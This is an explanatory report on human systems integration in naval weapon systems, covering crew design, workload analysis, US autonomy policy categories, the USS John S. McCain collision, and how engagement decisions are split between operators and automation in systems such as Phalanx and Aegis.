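# Human systems integration in naval weapon systems and the operator's role in unmanned engagement

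## What human systems integration is and how a naval engagement runs

Human systems integration (HSI) is the engineering discipline that designs crews, their training and their equipment together, so that people can do the work the system requires. Its practitioners count the sailor as part of the ship's performance, along with the hardware and software. Huber, Bost and Koscinski (2004), in *The Role of the Sailor as a Networked Element of Sea Power*, call it a marriage of systems engineering and behavioural science. They were writing for the HSI directorate of Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs and buys the US Navy's ships. The command told its programme managers to plan for human factors as early as 1985 but did not create the directorate until 2002.

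A warship's crew fights largely from screens in a closed compartment. Most of its members never see the aircraft and missiles they are fighting, and they rely on equipment for nearly everything they know about them. Computers now do part of the crew's work, and navies have begun to put weapons on vessels with nobody aboard. The person who authorises force therefore depends more and more on what a system shows them. Human systems integration (HSI) is the discipline responsible for making this arrangement work.

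### The seven domains

US practice divides HSI into seven domains: manpower, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and occupational health, force protection and survivability, and habitability. According to *Human Systems Integration* in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work, organisations choose the number and names of their domains to match their existing departments. Britain's defence standard also has seven domains, but one of them covers social and organisational matters. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, still organises its HSI guidebook by seven domains.

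Manpower is the number of people a system needs. Naval planners aim for "optimised manning", which Huber and colleagues define as the smallest crew consistent with risk, affordability, human performance and workload. The Littoral Combat Ship, a small surface combatant, was among the ships designed to sail with a smaller crew. Personnel concerns who those people are and what aptitudes and experience they have. Under the U.S. Navy's (2023) occupational standard for fire controlmen, the sailors who run weapon control equipment, a petty officer at paygrade E-4 analyses and engages air contacts, one at E-6 classifies them, and a chief at E-7 prioritises them. The standard also lists the abilities the job requires, including selective attention and deductive reasoning.

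Training gives those people the skills and keeps the skills current. In a pilot programme with the *Reagan* strike group, an officer combined training with test events wherever the two could share ships, aircraft and laboratories. Huber and colleagues estimated that this saved $2 million.

Human factors engineering fits consoles, displays and compartments to the bodies and minds of their users. The U.S. Navy's *FY2011 Naval Human Systems Integration Management Plan* describes a full-scale mock-up of the DDG 1000 destroyer's bridge, on which engineers at Dahlgren, a naval research centre in Virginia, spent $20,000. The work led to 19 design changes, five of them structural, and the Navy estimated that it avoided $22 million in costs. This return of more than a thousand to one deserves some caution, because an avoided cost is an estimate of money that nobody spent and the plan was making the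 case for HSI. It is still believable that the mock-up saved money, since moving a wall in a mock-up costs far less than moving the same wall in a ship.

Safety and occupational health covers accidents and gradual harm to the crew. The Naval Safety Center keeps a database of mishaps and hazards, which its analysts search for trends that designers can act on. Huber and colleagues cite a British maritime insurance study that attributed 80% of ship accidents to human error, though such a figure can include errors that poor equipment provoked.

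Force protection and survivability concerns whether the crew lives through an attack. One of its naval tasks is to detect the effects of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and shield sailors from them. Habitability covers living and working conditions at sea, such as privacy in berthing spaces and room for recreation.

Most design changes affect more than one domain. Debysingh (2021) reports in *NSWCPD’s Chief Engineer Lunch and Learn Focuses on Human System Integration* that the Naval Postgraduate School describes HSI as an approach that makes the trade-offs between domains explicit. Crew size is the obvious naval example. Admiral Vern Clark, then the head of the US Navy, warned that as crews shrank the service would increasingly need sailors "who are highly educated and expertly trained".

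A programme that counts only the salaries saved by a smaller crew will overstate its gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten watchstanders each need ten weeks of schooling, or 100 weeks in all. A redesign merges their jobs into six, but each of the six now covers more equipment and needs 18 weeks, or 108 in all. The Navy saves four salaries and four bunks, but it pays for eight more weeks of training at the start and another 18 weeks each time one of the six leaves. Recruiters must find people able to learn the wider job, and one sick sailor reduces the team by a sixth instead of a tenth. Frequent upgrades to combat systems can also force a navy to retrain its people regularly, according to an article from the naval affairs forum CIMSEC. The smaller crew may still be the better choice.

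The exchange can also go the other way. Debysingh recounts how the builders of the F119 fighter engine spent millions on an early mock-up and took advice from maintainers, who then needed fewer tools and people to service it. The engine won its competition against a rival with more thrust.

### From detection to firing

A warship's combat system consists of the sensors, computers, displays and weapons it fights with. The crew watches the tactical picture and directs the weapons from the combat information centre (CIC). Their work follows the detect-to-engage sequence, which the U.S. Navy breaks down for its fire controlmen into detection, localisation, classification, tracking, weapon selection and neutralisation. *Division Officer Training*, a U.S. Navy course sheet for junior officers, sets out who does what. The sheet dates from an older generation of equipment, and watch titles vary with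 the type of ship, but much of the division of labour has lasted. Under the Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), enlisted sailors still run the radars and identification equipment, interpret the picture and make recommendations to their seniors.

Enlisted operators monitor the sensors. One follows air contacts on the radar picture, another follows surface contacts, and an electronic warfare operator looks for emissions from other people's radars. None of these sensors gives a clean view, because rain, the earth's surface, deliberate jamming and the receiver's own circuits produce energy that can mask a target or resemble one. A single detection is not enough to shoot at, because a successful engagement needs repeated updates of the target's position and velocity, according to the same U.S. Navy manual. A track is the combat system's record of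 one detected object, with its position, motion and assigned identity.

An identification operator works to identify each track. Evidence can come from a transponder's reply to a coded challenge (identification friend or foe, or IFF), intelligence reports, a lookout's sighting, or radar emissions that the electronic warfare team has matched to the track. A tracking supervisor oversees these operators and is responsible for the accuracy of the contact information. The electronic warfare supervisor reports any threatening emitter directly to the officer running the ship's defence.

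That officer is the tactical action officer (TAO), the captain's representative for the use of weapons. In peacetime steaming, a CIC watch officer runs the compartment, evaluates incoming information and passes recommendations to the bridge. In wartime steaming and at general quarters, the TAO takes charge and the watch officer assists. The TAO is the main evaluator of the picture and may act on it within limits the captain sets. The captain designates each TAO in writing and will "usually" grant that person weapons release authority, according to the U.S. Navy sheet, so no position in the CIC carries the authority automatically.

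The U.S. Navy's *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control* teaches the final steps through an imaginary attack by an aircraft of "Nation Q". The officer on watch tells the CIC team what he intends, selects a surface-to-air missile, and reports the signs of hostile intent to the anti-air warfare commander, who warns this ship and the others that an attack is in progress. As the aircraft closes, a computer uses its course and speed to predict an intercept point within the missile's reach. The team reports this point to the officer and tells him that the weapon system has locked on, and he authorises "batteries release". On a real ship, a weapons coordinator would relay the firing order from the TAO to the missile team.

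After launch, if the target manoeuvres, the computer can send corrections to the missile, or the missile can correct itself. Operators then use the fire control radar to judge the result, and the crew normally keeps firing until the target is destroyed or too damaged to be a threat. In a study of naval command and control, the National Academies set similar boundaries for the sequence, from the first opportunity to detect a threat to the commander's assessment of the damage. They said that faster is better for everything in between, which is a continuing reason to give more of the steps to machines.

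Little raw evidence reaches the person with authority. By the time the TAO gives the order, operators and software have turned a set of noisy returns into a labeled symbol, and the TAO judges mostly from the label. Two terms from psychology describe what can go wrong at that point. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what it will do next. Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and time. The Navy has measured both at sea. Huber and colleagues describe a test aboard the destroyer USS *Chafee* that recorded what drove workload and situation awareness in the CIC, and how promptly its operators acted.

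### Unmanned, autonomous and "the loop"

Whether a vessel is unmanned is a separate question from whether its weapons are autonomous. An unmanned, or crewless, vessel has no one aboard, while an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on such weapons, defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator actively controls from somewhere else. If a crewless boat's gun fires only at targets chosen by a sailor ashore, the boat is unmanned but the gun is not autonomous. A fully crewed destroyer can carry a defensive weapon that picks its own targets once someone has switched it on. An unarmed vessel that steers itself across an ocean is highly autonomous, but the directive does not cover it.

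Official language does not always distinguish "autonomous" from "unmanned". When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he gave the preparatory work to the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. Academic writers more often refer to a human "in" or "on" the decision loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal and policy analysis from July 2026, matches the two vocabularies roughly as shown in the first two rows below. The third row adds a phrase in common use.

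| US policy class | Who selects the target | The operator's part | Loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | The operator | Chooses each target or specific target group | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Can step in and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon system without such supervision | The weapon | Activates it; no further input needed | Out of the loop |

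Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. A weapon that can choose and attack targets after activation is autonomous even if an operator is supervising it and can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets, track them, identify them, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select. These functions cover almost every job in the CIC sequence except the TAO's. The class also includes homing missiles that lock on only after launch. With these missiles, the operator relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker, once active, will find only the intended target.

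An operator may select a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship. It is unclear how far a group can scatter and still count as the same group. Just Security describes a tank formation that breaks up before a drone swarm arrives, and doubts whether the commander's original choice still covers a search for the separate tanks. The same problem could arise if a flotilla scatters.

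The definitions also mix what a weapon can do with what its users intend. They class a weapon as autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, but whether it is semi-autonomous depends on how its users intend it to engage. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. The same machine can therefore fall into either class, depending on its settings and the orders its users follow.

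The term "in the loop" is even less precise. Bloomberg reviewed the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 for a report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine applies the term to systems in which a human initiates the action, and also describes future systems in which AI initiates it while a human monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a statement that doesn't define which decisions are critical.

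These labels do not establish whether the human contributes much to the decision. A TAO might have ten seconds to accept a target that software has found, identified and ranked, with no means of checking the identification. If he presses the button, he has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. The label would be the same for an officer at the same console who had time to question the operators, a second sensor to consult and a working way to hold fire. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets no fixed level that would distinguish the two cases. This leaves open what a person must know and be able to do for an authorisation to count as a decision.

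## How the crew is designed into a naval weapon system, from requirement to test

Years before a ship sails, engineers decide which jobs software will do, how many sailors will share the rest and what each screen will show. These decisions determine much of what the ship's tactical action officer will know in a fight and how long he will have to think. In the United States, this work, called human systems integration (HSI), is a required part of buying a weapon system. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95 governs it, and the Department of War still cites that instruction when defining HSI.

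The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* (2011) lists the analyses and tests that make up human engineering work. The department revalidated it in 2016 and again in December 2020, so it is still in force. The department's *Human Engineering* (2020), better known as MIL-STD-1472H, contains 456 pages of design criteria that the finished equipment has to meet. Britain's Defence Standard 00-251 covers similar ground under the name human factors integration. It includes a social and organisational domain, under which engineers can formally examine how a watch team works together.

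### From the mission to the single task

The process starts with a mission and a gap in what the fleet can do. Under the U.S. Navy's 2011 plan, manpower analysts join at this point, before anyone has chosen a ship or a weapon. Officials then compare possible solutions, and HSI specialists help write manpower and training limits into the requirements for the preferred one. Huber and colleagues call the underlying study a top-down requirements analysis. It moves from missions to the functions the ship must perform, and then to what sailors must know and do. It might produce a requirement that the crew identify an unknown aircraft within a stated number of seconds.

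Function analysis breaks the mission into pieces such as detecting, tracking and identifying. Analysts aren't supposed to assume any particular equipment or level of human involvement. For example, "establish whether the contact answers a coded challenge" leaves open whether a person or a machine does the job, while "the operator checks the radar screen" already gives it to a person.

Engineers next allocate each function to people, hardware or software. They estimate how quickly and accurately an operator and the equipment would each perform it. Under the Department of Defense standard, they also consider the risk to the mission if they allocate a function wrongly, and the cost of selecting and training the people. Engineers still argue about which principles should guide this choice. Many allocations on a new ship come with its older radars and consoles, and engineers must check that these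 allocations fit the rest of the design.

An allocation can also go out of date. Mitchell Tindall and colleagues, writing on naval aviation in the US Naval Aerospace Experimental Psychology Society's *Call Signs* (2024), point out that the usual early steps of a military purchase do not specifically account for fast-changing technology such as AI. Software that could not identify aircraft reliably when the programme began may be able to by the time the ship is ready. The standard requires engineers to update their task analyses as the design changes, but this helps only if the programme still has the money and specialists.

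Task analysis divides each function that involves a person into tasks and compares the time each task needs with the time available. In an invented example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes over the radar horizon 24 kilometres away and will arrive in 80 seconds. The crew needs 10 seconds to establish a track and 25 to identify it, and the ship's own missile needs 20 to reach the target, which leaves the tactical action officer at most 25 seconds. If he needs 40 seconds to question two operators and check a second sensor, he will not have time, however well trained he is. The engineers could look for a sensor that detects the missile earlier, speed up identification, or have the captain decide some cases in advance. If they change nothing, the officer will approve what he is shown without checking it.

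Analysts study critical tasks in more detail, and the Department of Defense standard lists 23 points for them to settle about each one. These include the information the operator needs, the information he will actually have, the time available, the probability and severity of an error, the chance of recovering from it, and the feedback that shows whether an action worked. The analysis must cover both normal operation and damaged or degraded equipment. According to PPI's *Task Analysis/Task Allocation Report*, a contractor delivers the results in a report due 30 days before the preliminary design review. The same report covers the effect of working in chemical, biological or radiological protective gear. An operator wearing thick gloves may need a larger button, which is much easier to provide at this stage.

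### How much one watchstander can do

A workload analysis adds up the tasks that fall to each person. The simplest version multiplies how often each task occurs by how long it takes:

share of time occupied = sum of (times per hour × seconds each) ÷ 3,600

The table applies this to two operators in a CIC during a busy hour. The figures are invented.

| Operator | Task | Times per hour | Seconds each | Seconds per hour |
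|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Identify a new track | 24 | 45 | 1,080 |
| Identification | Recheck a doubtful track | 36 | 15 | 540 |
| Identification | Report or answer by voice | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| Electronic warfare | Examine a new radar emission | 20 | 36 | 720 |
| Electronic warfare | Match an emission to a track | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Electronic warfare | Report or answer by voice | 24 | 10 | 240 |

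The identification operator is busy for 1,980 seconds of the hour (55%) and the electronic warfare operator for 1,260 seconds (35%). A planner who wants a smaller crew could merge the two jobs, which together take 90% of one person's time. If 12 of each operator's voice exchanges were with the other, merging would remove 240 seconds of work and reduce the total to 83%. On paper, one sailor could then do both jobs and be free for a sixth of the hour.

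Tasks do not arrive at even intervals, however. If they arrive at random, vary randomly in length and wait their turn, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = occupied share ÷ (1 − occupied share) × average task length

This comes to about 25 seconds for the separate identification operator and about 110 seconds for the merged job, because the merged job has a higher occupied share and its remaining tasks are slightly longer on average. The missile in the earlier example would hit the ship in 80 seconds. A good operator would deal with the urgent track first, but he has to notice that it is urgent, and everything else then waits longer.

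The merged job also has less room for a surge. If every rate rises by half, the two separate operators are busy about 83% and 53% of the time, but the merged operator gets 75 seconds of work every minute, a load of 125%. The backlog grows until the surge ends or the operator starts skipping tasks.

A sum of seconds is a crude measure of workload. An operator can listen to a report while scanning a display but can't read two screens at once, so the Department of Defense standard breaks workload into visual, auditory, motor and cognitive parts. The sum also leaves out the effort of switching between jobs and remembering where each one stood. Engineers can estimate workload more accurately with a task network model, a computer simulation that runs a chain of tasks many times with varying durations. The standard includes such models among the methods to consider. Analysts must look for people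 with too little to do as well as too much. If they find either, the engineers are supposed to change the equipment or rearrange the tasks.

### What happened when the US Navy cut its crews

The US Navy had strong reasons to merge jobs. People account for up to 40% of a ship's lifetime cost, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers. The Navy funded many new technologies with the savings it expected from smaller crews. Some of that technology never arrived, some performed badly, and some needed a different kind of operator or maintainer, so the ship gained nothing. The article criticizes the Navy for treating "optimal manning" as a success before it was proven.

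The planners reversed the order of the analysis by fixing the crew size first and counting on the equipment to reduce the work to fit. The Navy's schedule makes this easy, because under the 2011 plan a programme delivers its approved manpower estimate as engineering development begins, before anyone has timed a sailor on the finished console. The Navy needs the estimate to budget for the crew, but a programme that never revises it will send the ship to sea with a crew size based on an untested estimate.

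A second problem is that the Navy's manpower formula assumes three watch sections when a ship is steaming ready to fight. Each sailor in those sections is on watch eight hours a day, or 56 hours a week, before any maintenance, training or paperwork. The formula also assumes that three sections provide enough people to maintain the ship and guard it in port. The U.S. Naval Institute article notes that studies by the Naval Postgraduate School and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, have undermined these assumptions. In research on rotating three-section watches, fatigue slowed people's reactions about as much as alcohol does at or above the legal driving limit.

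The article recommends adding a fourth watch section. This would reduce each person's watch to 42 hours a week, but a ship with 30 watch positions would need 120 qualified people instead of 90. On a ship already built around a small crew, finding berths for the extra 30 may be harder than finding the people.

Ships also sailed without all the sailors the formula called for. Unfilled posts at sea rose from about 1,500 in 2016 to more than 6,500 in 2017, a figure that appears only in a footnote in the Navy's review of that year's accidents. Adding posts to a manning document corrects an understated crew requirement, but it doesn't provide the sailors to fill those posts.

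The Navy rescinded optimal manning, and it has since enlarged the core crew of the Littoral Combat Ship and returned some sailors to its destroyers. It also began moving crews to watch schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm. A review for the Secretary of the Navy recommended measuring crews' real workload at intervals and after every upgrade, and keeping some spare capacity aboard. It is unclear exactly how much harm the smaller crews did, because the same ships also had packed schedules and heavy maintenance demands. But the case for cutting crews rested on savings that nobody had tested at sea, and the burden of proof should have been on the people making the cuts.

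### Prototypes, plans and contracts

Once engineers have a task analysis, they can build something for sailors to try, as they did with the DDG 1000 bridge. The U.S. Navy also built a cockpit simulator for the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft, to check the lighting and controls and whether crew members of different sizes could reach everything. The changes that followed affected communications, navigation and the division of tasks among the crew, and the Navy put the savings at more than $1 million.

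Engineers can spot a misplaced wall with a static mock-up, but they need a working simulation to see that an operator falls behind when 40 tracks appear. The Department of Defense standard describes mock-ups that imitate the exchange between user and system, so that engineers can compare layouts and crew sizes before they commit to a design. It suggests reusing the technology later in training simulators. Human engineering specialists also check the drawings against MIL-STD-1472.

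Brennan Cox, a Navy psychologist who also writes in *Call Signs*, argues that engineers need to keep consulting users throughout development because they will run into unexpected difficulties. He suggests giving each programme a translator who knows both engineering and operations. He also suggests that listeners repeat a request back to show they have understood it, as they do on military radio. Without this check, a sailor may ask for "fewer alerts" because he wants the system to suppress false ones, while the engineer thinks he wants a higher threshold for all of them.

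An HSI plan sets out who will do this work, when, and with what money. It may stand alone or form part of the programme's wider engineering plan, and it starts early even though its final entries concern tests. *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE International, is a newer guide for contractors. It numbers each requirement so that a programme can choose the ones it needs.

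The Department of Defense standard applies only when a contract cites it, and the office buying the system may cite all of it or only parts. This flexibility is also a weakness. In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Ratanaphruks (2026) explains that when the government asks for bids without mentioning human factors, a company that includes them makes its bid more expensive than those of competitors that leave them out. A contract can therefore contain almost no HSI, even if policy requires it in every programme.

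The Navy also has few people who can spot the omission. The U.S. Naval Institute article, written after the 2017 accidents, found that no Navy student had graduated in five years from the Naval Postgraduate School's resident master's programme in HSI. Uniformed specialists had no formal designation, so the degree did little for an officer's career.

### The USS *John S. McCain*

In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a merchant tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors on the destroyer died. The ship was out of service for more than a year, and repairs cost over $200 million. The accident happened on the bridge and involved no weapons, but it is the clearest recent case of controls, training and manning failing together on a warship.

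It began with one sailor handling both the steering and the throttles. The captain saw him struggling and ordered a second sailor to take the throttles at the neighbouring console. During the handover, the crew unintentionally moved the steering to that console as well. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported that he had lost steering, although it was still working from the other console. The crew then tried to slow down but reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which swung the ship further towards the tanker.

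The design of the controls made this mistake possible. A modernisation had given the ship a new steering system, and the U.S. Naval Institute article reports that the Navy's review found its display "so dense that it was unusable". Sailors therefore habitually switched to a backup mode, in which one console could take over steering without confirmation from the other. Although some HSI specialists were on station, they had done only a limited review of the design, and nobody discovered the system's flaws before installation.

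The remaining safeguards, training and manning, also failed. The crew had received incomplete training or documentation for the new equipment, and many watchstanders reported being tired or exhausted. They had only a few minutes to locate the steering control, in the dark, in a busy shipping lane. A rested crew that knew the console well might have found it in time.

Accounts of the accident differ over where the main fault lay. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the backup steering mode as a contributing factor. The U.S. Naval Institute article criticizes the Navy for holding the crew and its commanders accountable but not the acquisition system through which it bought the console.

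The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different fixes. Better training helps a crew as long as its members stay aboard and get enough sleep, while a console that clearly shows which station has the steering helps everyone who stands that watch. The standard's list for critical tasks includes feedback and error recovery, so an analyst who had applied it to "transfer steering" would have had a fair chance of finding the problem. According to the article, combat systems are also prone to crowded displays. In a CIC, the equivalent mistake would be for an operator to believe he has ordered a weapon to hold fire when another console controls it.

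### How testers measure the operator

Testers combine several indirect measures of workload and situation awareness because neither can be measured directly, as a radar's range can.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire. After a scenario the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and his own performance from 0 to 100, with poor performance scoring high. He then goes through all 15 possible pairs of these six and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to his workload. The number of times he picks an item becomes its weight:

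workload score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose he rates time pressure at 90 and picks it five times, so it contributes 450 points. If the other five items contribute 670, his score is 1,120 ÷ 15, or about 75.

The questionnaire is cheap and works well for comparing two consoles with the same operators. It is poor at finding short crises, because operators may not remember two minutes of overload in an otherwise quiet half-hour. There is also no agreed score at which a job becomes too hard. The questionnaire records only how the work felt, so an operator who has overlooked a hostile aircraft may report an easy watch.

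The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures an operator's situation awareness. Testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator, for example, where the nearest unidentified aircraft is, which contact threatens the ship, and which one will come within missile range next. These questions match the three parts of situation awareness, and the testers compare the answers with the simulator's record.

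SAGAT requires a scenario that testers can freeze, which rules out most trials on a ship at sea. It also relies on memory, so an experienced operator loses marks if he sensibly looks up a contact's altitude when he needs it instead of memorizing it. An operator with a high score understood the situation but may still have chosen the wrong response.

Response times and errors show what people did. Speed is easy to misread because the fastest operator may be the one who accepts every recommendation without checking it. Error rates are hard to estimate because the worst errors are rare. As a statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials. If a crew completes 60 trial engagements without misidentifying anything, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take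 300 trials without a mistake, and few test programmes can spare a trained crew and a ship, or even a simulator, for that long.

It makes sense to use these measures together, because a console that gives faster responses and similar workload scores but worse answers about the tactical picture has probably made it easier to act without understanding. The Navy's trial aboard USS *Chafee* combined them. Huber and colleagues claimed that the trial allowed their directorate to measure directly how HSI benefits sailors. This overstates what a baseline test can show, because it has no earlier or alternative design to compare with. The trial's value was in giving later tests a point of comparison.

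Cox writes in *Call Signs* that many benefits of HSI, such as fewer accidents, also depend on training, maintenance and command, so specialists find it hard to claim credit for them. He recommends measuring effects that can be traced to a design, such as a 20% reduction in training time. This is good advice for winning a budget argument, but it may favour improvements that are easy to price over those that matter most in combat.

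### Operational testing and early users

Developmental tests check whether the equipment meets its specification, while operational tests check whether a typical crew can accomplish its mission with it. In the US Navy, an independent command, the Operational Test and Evaluation Force, runs the operational tests. Programmes that take a faster route through the purchasing system still need some form of operational testing. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, says that service personnel should operate a prototype with as little help from the contractor as possible and, where feasible, carry out missions from planning to completion.

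A weapon system test should have operators work without coaching and should include target identification. A contractor's engineer who tells the operator what to press first hides the flaw that the test should find. A test that begins with a confirmed hostile target leaves out identification, which accounts for much of the difficulty.

Fatigue is harder to include in testing. The U.S. Naval Institute article recommends that the Navy evaluate interfaces at a programme's first milestone, using people as tired as a real crew would be. Most testers would find a rested crew easier to schedule, but a rested crew makes the equipment look better than it will weeks into a deployment.

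Operational testing comes late, when changes are expensive, so several reforms try to involve users sooner. Ratanaphruks examined whether the way the Pentagon buys software affects how much early user involvement there is. She used press releases, public reports and independent articles to score ten programmes on five equally weighted dimensions. Four covered the purchasing route and the developers' practices, and the fifth covered results such as usability findings and whether people willingly used the software. Most of the programmes belonged to the Army, but the sample included the Forge, a Navy software factory that works on ship upgrades.

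The highest-scoring programmes used newer contracting methods and either software-focused companies or older contractors working with such companies. Programmes that scored well on purchasing and practice also tended to have better results. DCGS-A, an Army intelligence system, scored at the low end. It was so hard to use that soldiers preferred commercial alternatives, though it improved after the Army changed vendors and adopted newer development methods. AFATDS, which directs artillery fire, did well with traditional contractors because soldiers and human factors specialists took part in its development.

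The study gives modest evidence that regular contact with users improves software. Part of its main finding, that high-scoring programmes use modern purchasing routes, is circular because using such a route raises a programme's score. The comparison with results avoids this problem, but it rests on ten cases and one researcher's ratings of public information. Ratanaphruks acknowledges that newer programmes may look better simply because critics have had less time to find fault with them. AFATDS is the most useful case for a navy because it suggests that an established contractor can build usable software if the programme keeps involving users.

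Ratanaphruks took some of her evidence on results from the annual reports of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the services' tests and reports to Congress. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the office's staff. The services still run their own operational tests, and a smaller office could concentrate on the most important programmes. But it will have fewer people to question a test plan that uses a rested crew or an easy scenario, and outsiders may find it harder to learn whether sailors can use what the Navy has bought.

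## How an engagement is divided between operator and machine

Engineers need to know how long an engagement will last before they can divide it between the crew and the software. A ship's own radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, so the earth's curvature limits how long the engagement can last.

### The time budget

Over a smooth sphere of radius R, a line of sight from height h touches the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, which extends their reach, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the earth's real radius. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the horizon distance between an antenna at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂ is:

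d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 800 metres per second covers it in 35. These times are best cases, because waves and rain can hide a small missile for some time after it crosses the horizon.

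The table reuses two invented times from the earlier example, 10 seconds to establish a track and another 25 to identify it. It also assumes that the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 6 kilometres from the ship, and that an interceptor takes 10 seconds to fly that far.

| Seconds after the missile crosses the horizon | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has a track | 10 | 10 |
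| The crew has identified it | 35 | 35 |
| Last useful moment to launch | 62 | 17 |
| The missile is 6 km away | 72 | 27 |
| The missile reaches the ship | 92 | 35 |

Against the slower missile, the tactical action officer (TAO) has 27 seconds to decide, but if he uses all of them, he has no time for a second shot. The operators finish identifying the faster missile at about the moment it hits, 18 seconds after the last point at which a launch would have been useful.

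Doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres would not solve the problem. It would move the horizon out to about 35 kilometres, adding 25 seconds against the slow missile but fewer than 10 against the fast one. Faster software would gain more time. If computers tracked and identified the fast missile in 5 seconds, the TAO would have 12 seconds to decide, but he would have to trust an identification he had no time to check. Designers therefore have to choose which steps to automate as well as how many.

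### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for describing these choices has ten levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control submersibles and their mechanical arms. Researchers have since reworded the levels, but the usual version is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
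|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
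| 10 | Decides and acts without any reference to the person |

For a weapon, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, because it reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with another track when the computer proposes to fire, the ship holds its fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6.

A ship may automate its radar completely and still leave the firing to a person, so a single level of automation cannot describe a whole engagement. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

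Phalanx and Aegis show how the stages work. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, a ship's last defence against missiles that have passed its longer-range weapons. Its maker, General Dynamics, claims in *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) that no other gun of its type in service can carry out everything from search to kill assessment by itself. Aegis is the much larger combat system of American cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system designed to work "from detection to kill", built around a radar that detects and tracks targets automatically and can follow more than 100 of them.

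| Stage | Phalanx in manual mode | Phalanx in automatic mode | Aegis with an automatic engagement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The gun's radar searches and tracks | The gun's radar searches and tracks | The ship's radar detects and tracks |
| Analysing it | The gun's computer evaluates the threat | The gun's computer evaluates the threat | Software compares each track with conditions the crew has set |
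| Choosing an action | The computer recommends firing; the operator decides | The computer decides; the operator can override it | Software decides for matching tracks; the TAO decides for the rest |
| Carrying it out | The operator fires; the computer aims | The computer aims and fires | Software controls the launch once a track matches |

Even in manual mode, a Phalanx operator does little except decide whether to fire. A computer recommends firing, and the operator may receive the recommendation in the combat information centre (CIC), which houses one of the gun's two control panels. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes people's work rather than simply taking it over, and can create new coordination demands. The Phalanx operator no longer has to aim, but someone in the crew now has to make sure the gun's mode suits the ships and aircraft nearby.

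### Making the decision in advance

Aegis crews can use doctrine statements to make part of the firing decision before a target appears. These statements are rules that set how the combat system treats tracks that meet given conditions. According to the US Navy training manual *Fire Control Systems*, operators use them to control the programs that run the radar, the command and decision system and the weapons. A crew can therefore use a rule to change how the ship tracks or classifies an object, or whether the ship fires at it.

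A hypothetical statement orders the system to engage any air track that is within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, heading almost directly for the ship and not answering the identification equipment. Before writing it, the crew has to answer most of the questions a TAO would ask during an attack, such as whether a silent transponder is enough evidence to engage and how close an unknown aircraft may come. When a missile arrives, the software only has to check the five conditions, which takes a fraction of a second.

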